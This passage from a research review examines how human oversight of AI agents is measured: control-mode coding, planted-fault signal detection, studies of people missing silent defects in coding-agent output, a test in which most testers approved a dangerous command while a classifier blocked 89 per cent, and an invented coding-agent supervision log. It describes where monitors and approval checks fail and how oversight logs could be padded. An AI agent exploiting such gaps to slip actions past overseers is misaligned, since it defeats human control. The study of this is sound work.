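The most serious threat to validity is that raters may judge a team's control by its results. Stanton and colleagues describe scrambled control as the mode in which most errors occur, and tactical control as having fewer errors than the modes below it. A rater who sees a team make several mistakes therefore has reason to call it scrambled, however it chose its actions. The finding that scrambled teams make more mistakes would then be true by definition. Stanton and colleagues also credit the best team's success to its constant planning and evaluation, but the rater may have noticed planning more readily in a team that was doing well.

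Research on situation awareness has faced this objection for decades. In 1995, the psychologist John Flach warned of circular reasoning in which investigators infer that a pilot lost situation awareness from his wrong response, then use that loss to explain the response. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker repeats the warning in *The danger of losing situation awareness*. The explanation "the team failed because it was in scrambled control" can be circular in the same way.

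Other measures of teams have the same problem. *Review on unobtrusive estimation of team processes underlying team situation awareness* lists the ways studies have estimated how well team members coordinate and how far they share an understanding of the task. One is to assume that better-performing teams are stronger on both.

Woltjer and colleagues use the match with the expert scores as evidence of validity, because they had no other performance measures. The match gives some support, since a measure of control that had no connection with flying well would be suspect. But if the mode always rose and fell with the expert score, it would add little more than a new name for that score.

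A good measure should relate to performance but sometimes diverge from it in a way the theory explains. *Adaptive Decision-Making Under Pressure* comes closest to showing this, because its players did worse when they planned ahead while feeling short of mental capacity. A study that inferred the control mode from the score could not have found planful control alongside poor results.

Raters who work from recordings could guard against this circularity by stopping the tape before the outcome of each decision appears. Researchers could also test for it by editing the displays in one simulator recording to make two versions, one in which the pressures recover and one in which they fall, and giving the versions to different raters. The team acts identically in both versions until the end, so any difference in the modes the raters assign should come from the outcome.

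### The charge that such concepts are folk models

Some critics go further and doubt whether concepts of this kind can be measured at all. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that research on people and machines relies too often on folk models, which are everyday explanations in scientific dress. Their main example is complacency, the idea that people stop checking automation because they trust it too much. They make three charges against folk models:

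- They replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea down into parts that researchers can measure.
- Nobody can refute them.
- People stretch them to cover situations that they were never meant to explain.

Their remedy is to rely less on uncertain states of mind that researchers have to infer, and more on characteristics of people's performance.

Situation awareness drew the same criticism. In 2008 the automation researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended it, along with mental workload and trust in automation. They cited the large body of experiments on each and argued that all three are distinct from performance, and that researchers can define them well enough to measure them through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports.

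A narrower defence of such concepts defines them operationally, so that situation awareness is whatever a particular test of it measures. Dekker attributes this view to Joost de Winter and objects that researchers don't keep to it, because they go on to use the concepts to explain accidents. If they did keep to it, the label assigned by Rauffet and colleagues' fuel rule would stand only for the levels in two tanks. Nobody could dispute the label, but it would no longer describe how the student planned.

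Another reply, *Broken components versus broken systems*, rejects the idea that situation awareness belongs to individuals and argues that systems lose it, not people. This is close to Hollnagel's view of control, which he assigns to people and machines together. The dispute is therefore partly about where awareness is located, not only about whether it can be measured.

### Whether the charge applies to control modes

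Hollnagel developed the contextual control model and has also criticized folk models. Woltjer and colleagues describe his models as deliberate alternatives to concepts such as workload and situation awareness, so it is fair to hold control modes to the standard he and Dekker set.

Control modes hold up fairly well against the criticism that they only replace one label with another. The model breaks control down into four criteria, and the Lund protocol breaks it down further into questions such as whether anyone is seeking information. Some of the criteria are still only adjectives, but a team would know where to begin replacing them with counts.

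They are less useful for refuting the model. The model makes some predictions that could fail, such as that people will pass through neighbouring modes in order. Stanton and colleagues saw hardly any skipped modes and Rauffet and colleagues saw them in nearly a third of the changes, yet both reported that their results agreed with the model. If both results fit, the prediction doesn't rule out much. The link with time has a similar weakness, because ample time can be either a cause or a result of good control, as with the 747 crews.

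An experiment could still refute the model, but researchers have to commit to predictions beforehand. They could state what share of skipped modes would count against the model for intervals of a given length. They could also set the time limits themselves and predict which mode most people will reach under each one. Feigh and Pritchett describe time constraints as a major factor in the control mode people work in, so the model's supporters should be willing to test this prediction.

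The criticism of stretching applies more to how researchers have used the modes than to the model. They have coded students on a gas network, fire officers, airline crews and port operators, in units ranging from one minute to a whole phase of flight. Woltjer and colleagues recommend adapting the models' vocabulary and number of layers to each field of work. That makes the codes more useful to people in that field, but "tactical" may then mean very different things in a port and in a cockpit.

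Subjectively available time is the most difficult variable to handle, because the contextual control model treats it as the main influence on the mode, yet it is the kind of inferred mental state that Dekker and Hollnagel wanted to de-emphasize. Measures that record only what people do are closer to their remedy, but they lose the model's main explanation of why control changes. Asking people how much time they felt they had keeps that explanation but is open to the same objections as a questionnaire on situation awareness. The defence that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens made could apply here too, but it rested on decades of experiments, while the contextual control model has only a small number of studies, few of which reuse a measure.

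## How human oversight of AI systems is measured now

Researchers who study how people oversee AI systems mostly count the faults a person catches or search logs for what the person did, rather than infer states such as control modes. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, defines human oversight as at least one person monitoring an automated system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. Counting the faults caught tests whether the evaluation worked. Logs show how often people intervened, but not whether they should have. A measure of control modes or layers would have to add information that neither fault counts nor logs provide.

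### Planting faults and counting catches

Researchers can count the faults an overseer catches only if they know which of the system's actions were wrong. In ordinary work people often find that out much later or never, so researchers plant faults among sound actions and count how many the overseer rejects. They also have to count the sound actions the overseer rejects, because rejecting everything would catch every fault and make the system useless.

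Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well the overseer can tell faulty outputs from sound ones, from response bias, which is how readily the overseer rejects outputs in general. The share of faulty outputs an overseer catches depends on both, so it can't measure either one alone.

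In an invented example, a supervisor reviews 200 actions by an AI agent, and researchers have planted faults in 20 of them.

| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty actions | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Sound actions | 9 | 171 | 180 |

She catches 70 per cent of the faults and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the sound actions. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

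The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Here d′ is 0.52 − (−1.64), or about 2.2. A supervisor who rejected actions at random would reject both kinds at the same rate and have a d′ of 0.

Signal detection theory assumes that each action makes a reviewer more or less suspicious, and that she rejects those that raise her suspicion above some threshold. A reviewer who catches 70 per cent of faulty actions and wrongly rejects 9 of 180 sound ones could catch 90 per cent by lowering her threshold, without getting any better at telling faulty actions from sound ones, but she would then wrongly reject about 34 sound actions. So if a training course raises the catch rate from 70 to 90 per cent, researchers need to count false rejections to tell whether people have learned to see faults better or have just become more suspicious.

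With only 20 faults, the 95 per cent interval around the 70 per cent catch rate runs from roughly 48 to 85 per cent, and the interval around d′ runs from about 1.5 to 2.8. Estimating the catch rate to within ten points either way would take about 80 faults, or 800 actions to review if one in ten is faulty. Researchers could plant faults more densely, but the supervisor would soon learn to expect them. Faults are probably much rarer in real work. If one action in 1,000 were faulty, a supervisor with the same catch and false-alarm rates would reject about 70 sound actions for every fault she caught, and she might well become less vigilant.

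*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) presents a framework that also treats monitoring as signal detection. It says people can miss the cues because of a poor interface, too little time, or lapses in attention, motivation or training. A d′ value therefore describes a person using a particular interface on a particular set of faults, and it may not apply to another set.

### What people catch when they supervise agents

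In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects in a coding agent's work. The 36 participants, all with at least basic Python, each did six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

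Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39 per cent. The rate ranged from 8 per cent on the hardest task to 75 per cent on the easiest, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The measure covers only faulty code, so a participant who rewrote everything could score well.

The study is most useful for showing where the checking broke down. In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Asking the agent to check its own code might not expose this, and neither might a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced each attempt through the checking steps in two rounds of tasks, the second after participants had seen their results.

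| Step reached | Round 1 (36 attempts) | Round 2 (35 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it by this route | 9 | 17 |

Nearly everyone did some extra checking in both rounds, so a count of checks would have shown no improvement. Participants improved most clearly at recognising and fixing defects. They fixed two more defects by reading and editing the code directly.

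In four attempts, participants recognised the defect but failed to fix it. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, describes the overseer's job as detecting malfunctions or violations of rights and then intervening accordingly. These are separate steps, and a study that reports only the final result doesn't show which one failed.

Unlike most of the control mode studies, Dissanayake and colleagues also had a second researcher independently code about a quarter of the participants' messages and tests, and published the agreement before discussion. It was 75 per cent, with a weighted kappa of 0.63.

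Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. If the effect is real, each planted fault that a supervisor discovers makes her more alert for a short while, so a test with many faults will overestimate how alert she usually is.

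### Real errors instead of planted ones

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology firm judge answers from Magentic-UI, an agent that looks things up in a web browser. Each person judged eight finished answers, with about five minutes for each. Half of the answers were wrong because of errors the agent had really made. Participants used an ordinary display of the agent's steps for four answers, and for the other four a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

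People judged 73 per cent of the answers correctly with the ordinary display and 77 per cent with the new one. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole difference comes from the correct answers, of which they rejected two with the ordinary display and none with the new one.

These counts also show how easily d′ changes in a small study. It can't be calculated when nobody makes a false rejection, so researchers commonly add a half to each count and one to each total. With that correction, d′ rises from about 1.4 to about 2.2. The increase is weak evidence of better sensitivity because it depends on two judgements, and people caught no more errors than before. Studies should publish the rates of caught errors and false rejections as well as d′.

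With real errors, people may disagree about what counts as wrong, a problem that planted errors mostly avoid. In an earlier study by the same group, 12 people ran Magentic-UI on tasks such as collecting a website's tuna appetisers in a file. Some changed their idea of a correct result as they worked, and the researchers adjusted their criteria to match. One noticed an error but thought it acceptable. Researchers can choose to plant only clear errors, but they then leave out the judgement calls that take up much of a supervisor's time.

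Some faults also can't be detected from any single output. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment in which requiring physicians to make their own assessment, a form of cognitive forcing, did not improve their oversight. The article suggests that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect biases because they can monitor many cases at once. A physician who sees one patient at a time can't be expected to notice that a system is slightly worse for one group, so her detection rate for such faults is a poor measure of her attentiveness.

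### How sure people are

Supervisors' confidence is a poor guide to how well they checked, although asking them would be much easier than measuring their checking directly. In the coding study, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 silent defects they left in place. In the study of Magentic-UI, people who accepted a wrong answer had an average confidence of 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary display and 4.8 with the new, better-organised one.

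Dissanayake and colleagues learned more by asking people how thoroughly they had checked. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On a five-point scale, they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. But people who gave themselves higher ratings overall didn't generally check more. Thoroughness ratings may therefore be useful for comparing the same supervisor on different days, but much less useful for comparing different supervisors.

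Participants also spent longer on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8) and went without typing for a larger share of the time (62 against 43 per cent). Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, so time on task is partly a result of catching the defect. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably indicate whether participants had dealt with the defect.

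### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command, and a reviewer who approves a harmful one may have no later chance to stop it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of such approvals. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier, rather than the user, checks its actions. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

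Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers' refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. A ten-minute test would therefore probably overstate how well people oversee AI systems.

The test has no false rejection rate for the testers, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity (d′). In Anthropic's logs, users reject 3 per cent of permission prompts. If the testers had rejected ordinary prompts at that rate, their d′ would be about 0.8, but if they had rejected them as often as the dangerous one, it would be 0. Comparing the testers with auto mode also requires auto mode's false rejection rate, because a stricter classifier blocks more safe commands too.

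The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user, though they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the product. Willison (2026), an outside commentator, finds it believable that people tire of confirming things, but his blog post on the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, also points out that auto mode still let 11 per cent of the commands through.

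Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If both had checked every command, the share blocked would have risen from 89.0 per cent with auto mode alone to 89.6 per cent. A human check is most valuable where it catches what the automatic check misses, and on these commands it added almost nothing.

### Approvals and interruptions in the logs

Experiments like these are expensive, while logs of ordinary use cost little and cover far more people. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts and took this as a sign that many were clicking without reading. Anthropic may be right, and the tester experiment supports its interpretation, but the approval rate alone can't show it. If 3 per cent of commands were unsound, a supervisor who rejected exactly those commands and one who rejected 3 per cent at random would both approve 97 per cent.

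Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. But a plan gives people more to disagree with, and they may reject one because they prefer a different approach rather than because they caught a mistake.

The approval rate also excludes actions that users never had to approve. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several plans, so approval rates will cover a shrinking share of what agents do.

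Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic attributes these patterns to experienced users watching the agent and stepping in when needed instead of approving every step.

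This is plausible, but other explanations also fit the logs. Someone who approves each step has little reason to interrupt, so part of the rise in interruptions comes from switching approvals off. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. And people who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

Users often interrupt agents for reasons other than catching faults. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent). In 17 per cent the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help. Claude classified the reasons, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited how far people could check its classifications. Inside Anthropic, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December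 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions can therefore mean that the agent needs less correcting, so a count is hard to interpret without knowing how many interventions the work required.

Neither of Anthropic's publications reports how long people take on each approval. These times would be useful because someone who approves a long command in half a second can't have read it. But quickly approving a familiar, harmless command is good oversight, so researchers would have to compare times for commands of similar length and risk.

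Logs of approvals and interruptions also miss oversight that happens before an agent starts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four forms of oversight work: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the result. A developer who restricts an agent's access in advance may never need to interrupt it, so an interruption count would miss her oversight.

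### Reviewing what agents have written

When agents write code faster than people can follow, much of the oversight shifts to reviewing finished work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this at a software company whose technology chief had asked engineers to double their output with AI. It analyses 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code that colleagues review before merging) by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

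The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a substantive review, which He and colleagues define as one with a comment written by a person, fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

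These shares fell even though the median reviewer went on writing about three commented reviews a month, while the number of approvals without comment doubled. By a rough calculation, the total number of pull requests with a substantive review rose by about two thirds, so people did more reviewing than before, but it covered a smaller share of the code.

Comments are also an imperfect sign of care, since a reviewer may read every line and approve without commenting, or write "nice" without reading the code. He and colleagues therefore looked for harm after the code was merged. The share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures don't capture defects, incidents and code that becomes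 hard to maintain. The results therefore can't show how many faults the lost reviews would have caught. Planting faults in a sample of pull requests could show this, if the company removed them before they reached customers.

### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act asks for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *The AI Act in a law enforcement context* explains that the article calls for measures, either built into the system or carried out by its user, that let a person interpret the output correctly. According to *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, a hospital must assign qualified staff to each high-risk system and give them the authority and technical means to adapt it or switch it off. These staff should recognise unreliable outputs and resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions without enough scrutiny.

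The article describes what overseers should be able to do, but sets no minimum rate for catching errors or minimum time per decision. It sets a number of checks only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A hospital could therefore appoint a supervisor, install an off switch and document both without finding out whether the supervisor would notice a wrong diagnosis. The guide recommends dashboards that explain the system's output, which may help. The Magentic-UI experiment is a good reason to test them with planted faults first, because its clearer display made people more confident without helping them catch more errors.

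Police interview transcripts would be one of the easier places to run such a test. *The AI Act in a law enforcement context* proposes that an examiner check each automatic transcript and correct its errors. Because the recording shows what the speaker said, a researcher could plant wrong words in the transcript and count how many the examiner corrects. The paper also warns that human transcribers can introduce bias, for example by changing the text to favour the prosecution, so the researcher would also have to count the correct words that examiners changed.

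## Applying control-mode and control-layer measures to the oversight of AI agents

Planting wrong words in a police transcript would show how many an examiner catches, but not how she checks the transcript. She might follow a plan, checking names and dates first because they matter most in court, or she might correct whatever happens to look odd. Control modes and control layers describe this difference, so measuring them could add information that a count of catches lacks. No published study seems to have applied the contextual control model, the extended control model or the Joint Control Framework to people who supervise agents built on language models. The case for doing so is extrapolated from research in cockpits, control rooms and simulators, and still needs a direct test.

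### The nearest studies

*Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025) uses the six levels of the Joint Control Framework to describe what air traffic controllers might hand over to an assistant. The assistant was a prototype that put dialogue windows on a simulator's screen, not an agent that plans its own work. The controllers accepted a version that coordinated routes with a neighbouring sector but doubted one that resolved conflicts between aircraft, because other aircraft could ask for a new route at any time and the controllers couldn't tell how the assistant would react.

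They then helped to design a third version for a flight from Norway to Poland that has to take a detour before it can turn onto a direct route. The wait can last 30 minutes. The controller tells the assistant to watch for the moment when the direct route avoids all restricted areas, and the assistant reports it. The controller then needs about ten seconds to check for other traffic. In the framework's terms, the assistant takes over checking routes (level 2) to relieve the controller's workload (level 4).

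This clearly describes what the controller delegates, but the workshop did not measure how well anyone oversaw the assistant. A recording of the controller would also contain nothing about this flight for up to half an hour, which is fine as long as the assistant reports reliably. In the first two versions, the assistant took a default action if the controller did not respond before a timer ran out.

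Söderholm's *Pace*, a research poster from Linköping University, describes using the framework to model the timing of decisions when operators supervise autonomous vessels. He had recorded their eye movements, control actions and radio calls, but did not yet report results. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) studied people supervising coding agents, but started from an older framework by Thomas Sheridan. They watched 19 experienced developers think aloud for about 40 minutes each and had them draw their own way of working. From this they identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching (correcting the agent with another prompt), fixing by hand, and updating the files that guide the agent in later jobs.

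These stages are easier to recognise in a log than control modes. But a stage describes what the developer is doing at one point in the job, while control layers run in parallel, and the labels "monitoring" and "waiting" don't show how far ahead she is thinking.

### An invented hour with a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add text-message reminders to a clinic's booking system. In the invented log below, the agent takes about 150 actions in an hour, most of them without asking permission. Two coders have placed each of the developer's entries on one control layer by these rules:

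- Targeting: she sets or changes what the job has to achieve.
- Monitoring: she puts the steps in order, or checks the work so far against the plan.
- Regulating: she directs or checks a single step.
- Tracking: she deals with a single command or output.

An entry that fits two layers goes on the upper one. The coders ignore the agent's own actions and any stretch without input.

| Minute | What the log records | Coder A | Coder B |
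|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Writes the instructions: remind patients the day before, never text anyone twice, contact no real patients before she has reviewed the code | Targeting | Targeting |
| 6–9 | Reads the agent's plan and moves the settings page to the end | Monitoring | Monitoring |
| 10–13 | Approves 7 commands in about 2 seconds each | Tracking | Tracking |
| 13–24 | No input; the agent takes 46 actions | – | – |
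| 24 | Rejects a command after 20 seconds because it would text real patients | Tracking | Tracking |
| 25 | Tells the agent to use a test account and leave the live test until last | Monitoring | Monitoring |
| 31 | Runs the tests; one fails, and she asks the agent to fix it | Regulating | Regulating |
| 35 | The clinic moves the deadline from Friday to this evening; she drops the settings page | Targeting | Monitoring |
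| 40–45 | Approves 12 commands in about 1 second each | Tracking | Tracking |
| 46 | Opens a sample reminder that gives the appointment an hour late, types "odd", and approves the next command after 3 seconds | Tracking | Monitoring |
| 51 | Runs the tests; all pass | Regulating | Regulating |
| 52–58 | Reads the changes to two of the nine files and merges the work | Monitoring | Monitoring |

The coders disagree at two points, and both readings are reasonable. At minute 35, coder A thinks the developer's job changed, because the clinic will no longer get a settings page, while coder B thinks the job was always to send reminders and she only cut a step. At minute 46, coder B sees her checking the work so far, while coder A sees her glance at one output without comparing it with anything.

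Coders A and B agree on 9 of 11 entries, a kappa of 0.75, which would look respectable in a published study. But Woltjer and colleagues compared their A330 crews by the ratio of goal setting to planning, and the same ratio here (targeting to monitoring) is 0.67 for coder A and 0.20 for coder B. The two disagreements, both defensible, change the ratio more than threefold because the log contains so few entries on the upper layers.

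The coders also give each ten minutes a control mode, choosing the one that fits most of what she does:

- Strategic: she prepares for problems that haven't arisen yet, or weighs several goals.
- Tactical: she follows a plan or a known procedure and checks results against it.
- Opportunistic: she responds to whatever has just come up and checks only that.
- Scrambled: her actions have no visible connection with a plan or with the last result.

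For a stretch of silence, they judge by what comes just before and after.

| Minutes | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Strategic | Strategic |
| 10–20 | Tactical | Opportunistic |
| 20–30 | Tactical | Tactical |
| 30–40 | Tactical | Opportunistic |
| 40–50 | Opportunistic | Opportunistic |
| 50–60 | Tactical | Tactical |

Here the two coders agree on four of six periods, a kappa of 0.5. In the second period she approves seven commands and then falls silent. Coder A thinks she is letting a good plan run, and points out that she noticed the dangerous command at minute 24. Coder B thinks she answered the prompts as they came, then looked away until the agent's request for permission drew her attention back. The log fits both accounts. In the fourth period the coders disagree about her motive. She may have dropped the settings page because she worked out what she could finish before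 the evening, or because it was the easiest thing to drop.

Real coders might agree more or less often than these two, but they would probably have trouble in the same places, because a log records actions but few of the reasons for them.

### What the codes could add to a catch rate

If researchers planted the wrong appointment time in the sample reminder, a catch rate would record the same miss for a developer who saw the wrong time and did nothing about it as for one who never opened the sample. The two need different help. A better display of the output probably wouldn't help the first developer, but the second might only need the sample put in front of her.

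Researchers can also use the layer codes to compare the two things she noticed. She changed her plan a minute after noticing the dangerous command at minute 24, but noticing the odd time at minute 46 led to no change. Woltjer and colleagues saw the same pattern in weaker airline crews. Developers do sometimes respond to a discovery at a higher layer. Those whom Park and colleagues observed stopped the agent and went back to planning when they saw a fundamental problem. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and Passi did this because redirecting a running agent rarely got it back on track. Researchers could count how many of the problems a supervisor remarks on lead to a change of plan or goal, and measure how long the change takes.

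A second advantage is that control modes and layers can be coded even when no fault occurs. If one action in a thousand were faulty and an agent took 150 actions an hour, about 86 per cent of hours would contain no fault, and a catch rate could not be calculated for them. Planting faults would give people something to catch but may make them more alert than usual. Every hour can be coded for mode and layer activity, so a company could see supervision slipping from tactical to opportunistic over a month in which nothing went wrong.

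Watching for signs that a person's control mode is slipping is only useful if those slips lead to missed faults later. Simulator evidence makes this plausible for crews flying an aircraft. A developer who reads an agent's plan, approves it and comes back half an hour later has a very different job, and it isn't obvious that the same signs would matter.

### The problem of silence

The most serious obstacle to using either model with agents seems to be that a supervisor's silence is ambiguous. If she types nothing for eleven minutes, she may have planned so well that she has nothing to add, or she may have left the room. Unlike a cockpit crew, someone supervising an agent alone has little reason to say anything, especially when the agent works well.

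The developers in the study by Park and colleagues treated waiting as a separate stage from monitoring. One used the time to plan and start the next piece of work. Another mentioned watching YouTube. A third read the agent's output briefly, did something else, and stopped the agent if it looked badly wrong when they came back. Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit threads, in which developers described how a well-structured plan let them wait where they would otherwise have monitored, so by their account a developer's silence is partly the result of good supervision earlier on.

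*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar argument on philosophical grounds. People could keep substantive control of an agent without monitoring it continuously, provided that its actions keep following the plans, values and commitments they set out beforehand. A silent supervisor could then be fully in strategic control, but a supervisor who wrote a careless plan and stopped paying attention would be just as silent.

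The four control modes don't separate these people, because all four describe how somebody chooses their next action. The developer at lunch isn't choosing an action, so even "scrambled" would be wrong. *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (2025) describes a version of the contextual control model that splits tactical control into attended and unattended. Unattended control is the closest fit, if it means following a familiar procedure without much thought, but the developer at lunch isn't following a procedure.

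Eye tracking can show that a developer was away from the screen, but not that she took in what was on it. In *Gorillas on a boat* (2023), 32 people supervised a simulated autonomous ferry, and half of them failed to notice that one of the passengers was a gorilla. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 16 had looked straight at it.

Some people who look absent are still supervising a little. The developers whom Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed rarely watched their agents in real time, and some relied on cues such as an unusually long run. A developer relying on run length would react to an agent that got stuck but would have no reason to react to one that finished quickly and did the wrong thing.

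Researchers should give silence its own code, such as "no evidence", and report how much of the session it takes up. They could also interrupt the person overseeing the agent at a few random moments to ask what the agent is working on and what it should do next. Someone who had been away but had planned well might answer the second question correctly, which is a fair result because she does know where the work is going. The questions would also draw people's attention back to the agent, so they can't be frequent.

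### Speed, and whose control it is

In the invented log, the person overseeing the agent took no actions for eleven minutes, while the agent acted about once every 14 seconds. A single control-mode code for a ten-minute interval in that period would cover about 40 actions, all of them the agent's. Shorter intervals wouldn't help much, because most would contain none of her actions. Dividing the session where the agent finishes a step or asks a question would make more sense, because she can most easily judge and redirect it then.

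A person can also judge well but respond too late to control the agent. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) concludes that delays in monitoring and intervention can make otherwise valid control actions ineffective. The rejection at minute 24 stopped the messages only because the agent had to ask first. If it had been allowed to run such commands without asking, it would have texted the patients while she was still reading, and a coder looking at how she made her decision could still have called it tactical. Studies that code control modes therefore also need to measure delay, for example by counting the actions the agent took between the event and the person's response.

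Coders also have to decide whether to rate the developer, the agent or the pair. Rating the pair, as Hollnagel's theory does, can be badly misleading about oversight, because an agent that writes a detailed plan, follows it and tests the result would make the pair look tactical even if the developer had approved everything without reading it. The agent's plan isn't reliable evidence of what it did either, yet Dhanorkar and Passi found that developers often treated the plan as a faithful account when reviewing the agent's work.

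The question "who is in control?" probably needs a separate answer for each layer. In 2026, Lundberg, Duchevet and Spyrou assessed six concepts for digital assistants in aviation by level of cognitive control and level of automation. Most of the concepts covered several levels of automation. They argue that analysts should also ask "control over what?" In the clinic example, the agent does nearly all the tracking and most of the regulating, and it drafts the plan, while the developer sets the goal. An oversight study should code the person and the agent separately and then describe them together, because a single code would miss the most important case, in which the agent is planning and nobody is supervising.

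### When a better-looking mode is worse

Giving supervisors a target, such as 80 per cent of their time in tactical control or above, could reward planning when there is too little time for it. In the air traffic control game, planning while short of time or capacity was associated with worse results. Reading all nine files in order might be good planning if the clinic's developer had until Friday, but the wrong choice when she has only until this evening. A score that rewards the higher mode would still encourage her to do it.

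Setting a target for the layer codes would also change what supervisors write and say, which is what the codes are based on. Typing "checking this against the plan" before approving a command takes almost no effort, so a firm that wanted evidence of human oversight for Article 14 could produce logs full of goals and plans without anyone checking the agent's work more carefully. Catch rates are harder to fake, at least while people don't know where the planted faults are. The codes seem better suited to research and to testing displays than to judging individual supervisors, and any audit that uses them should also include planted faults.

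### The test of being in control

In *Hollnagel's test*, Woods and Branlat (2010) describe two questions that Hollnagel asks about any change in technology: what does it mean to be in control, and how can people's control be amplified? The test doesn't identify which mode a person is in or give a score. Woods and Branlat applied it to systems in which many processes depend on one another, so that a change in one spreads to the rest.

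On the first question, they say that to be in control of such a system, people must be able to navigate those dependencies. On the second, they say people need tools that reveal the relevant dependencies and help them anticipate how an action's effects will spread and judge those effects against their goals.

An overseer of an agent would then have to do more than decide whether each command is acceptable. Suppose the reminders are an hour late because the agent changed how the booking system handles the clocks going back, and the doctors' calendar reads the same setting. Each edit might look harmless, and a developer could reasonably approve them all. To pass the test, she would need to know that the calendar depends on the setting, expect the change to affect it, and see that this conflicts with what the clinic wants. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) make the related point,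 from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, that a small mistake can cascade through later work because agents act quickly and across many systems at once.

The test can identify a problem that the control modes miss. A person who plans far ahead from a mistaken understanding can count as strategic but would fail the test, because she would be wrong about where the effects go. Researchers could also use the test as a measurement. Before a few of the approvals, they could ask the developer to name what else the change will affect, and compare her answer with a list of the parts of the system that use the changed code. Software can draw up much of that list, but someone who knows the clinic would have to add effects outside the code, such as a receptionist having to answer calls from confused patients.

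Woods and Branlat also describe a shift from supervisory control, in which one person oversees an automated process, to polycentric control, in which several centres each control a part and have to adjust to one another. Much software work already looks like this. One developer directs the agent, a colleague reviews the changes, a security team decides which systems the agent may reach, and an automatic classifier blocks some commands. Each could control its own part well while nobody notices that the reminders and the calendar share a setting. Rating the developer's mode wouldn't reveal this. Researchers would have to assess all of them together and ask whether anyone in the arrangement could have seen the dependency and had the authority to act on it.

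### A study that could settle the matter

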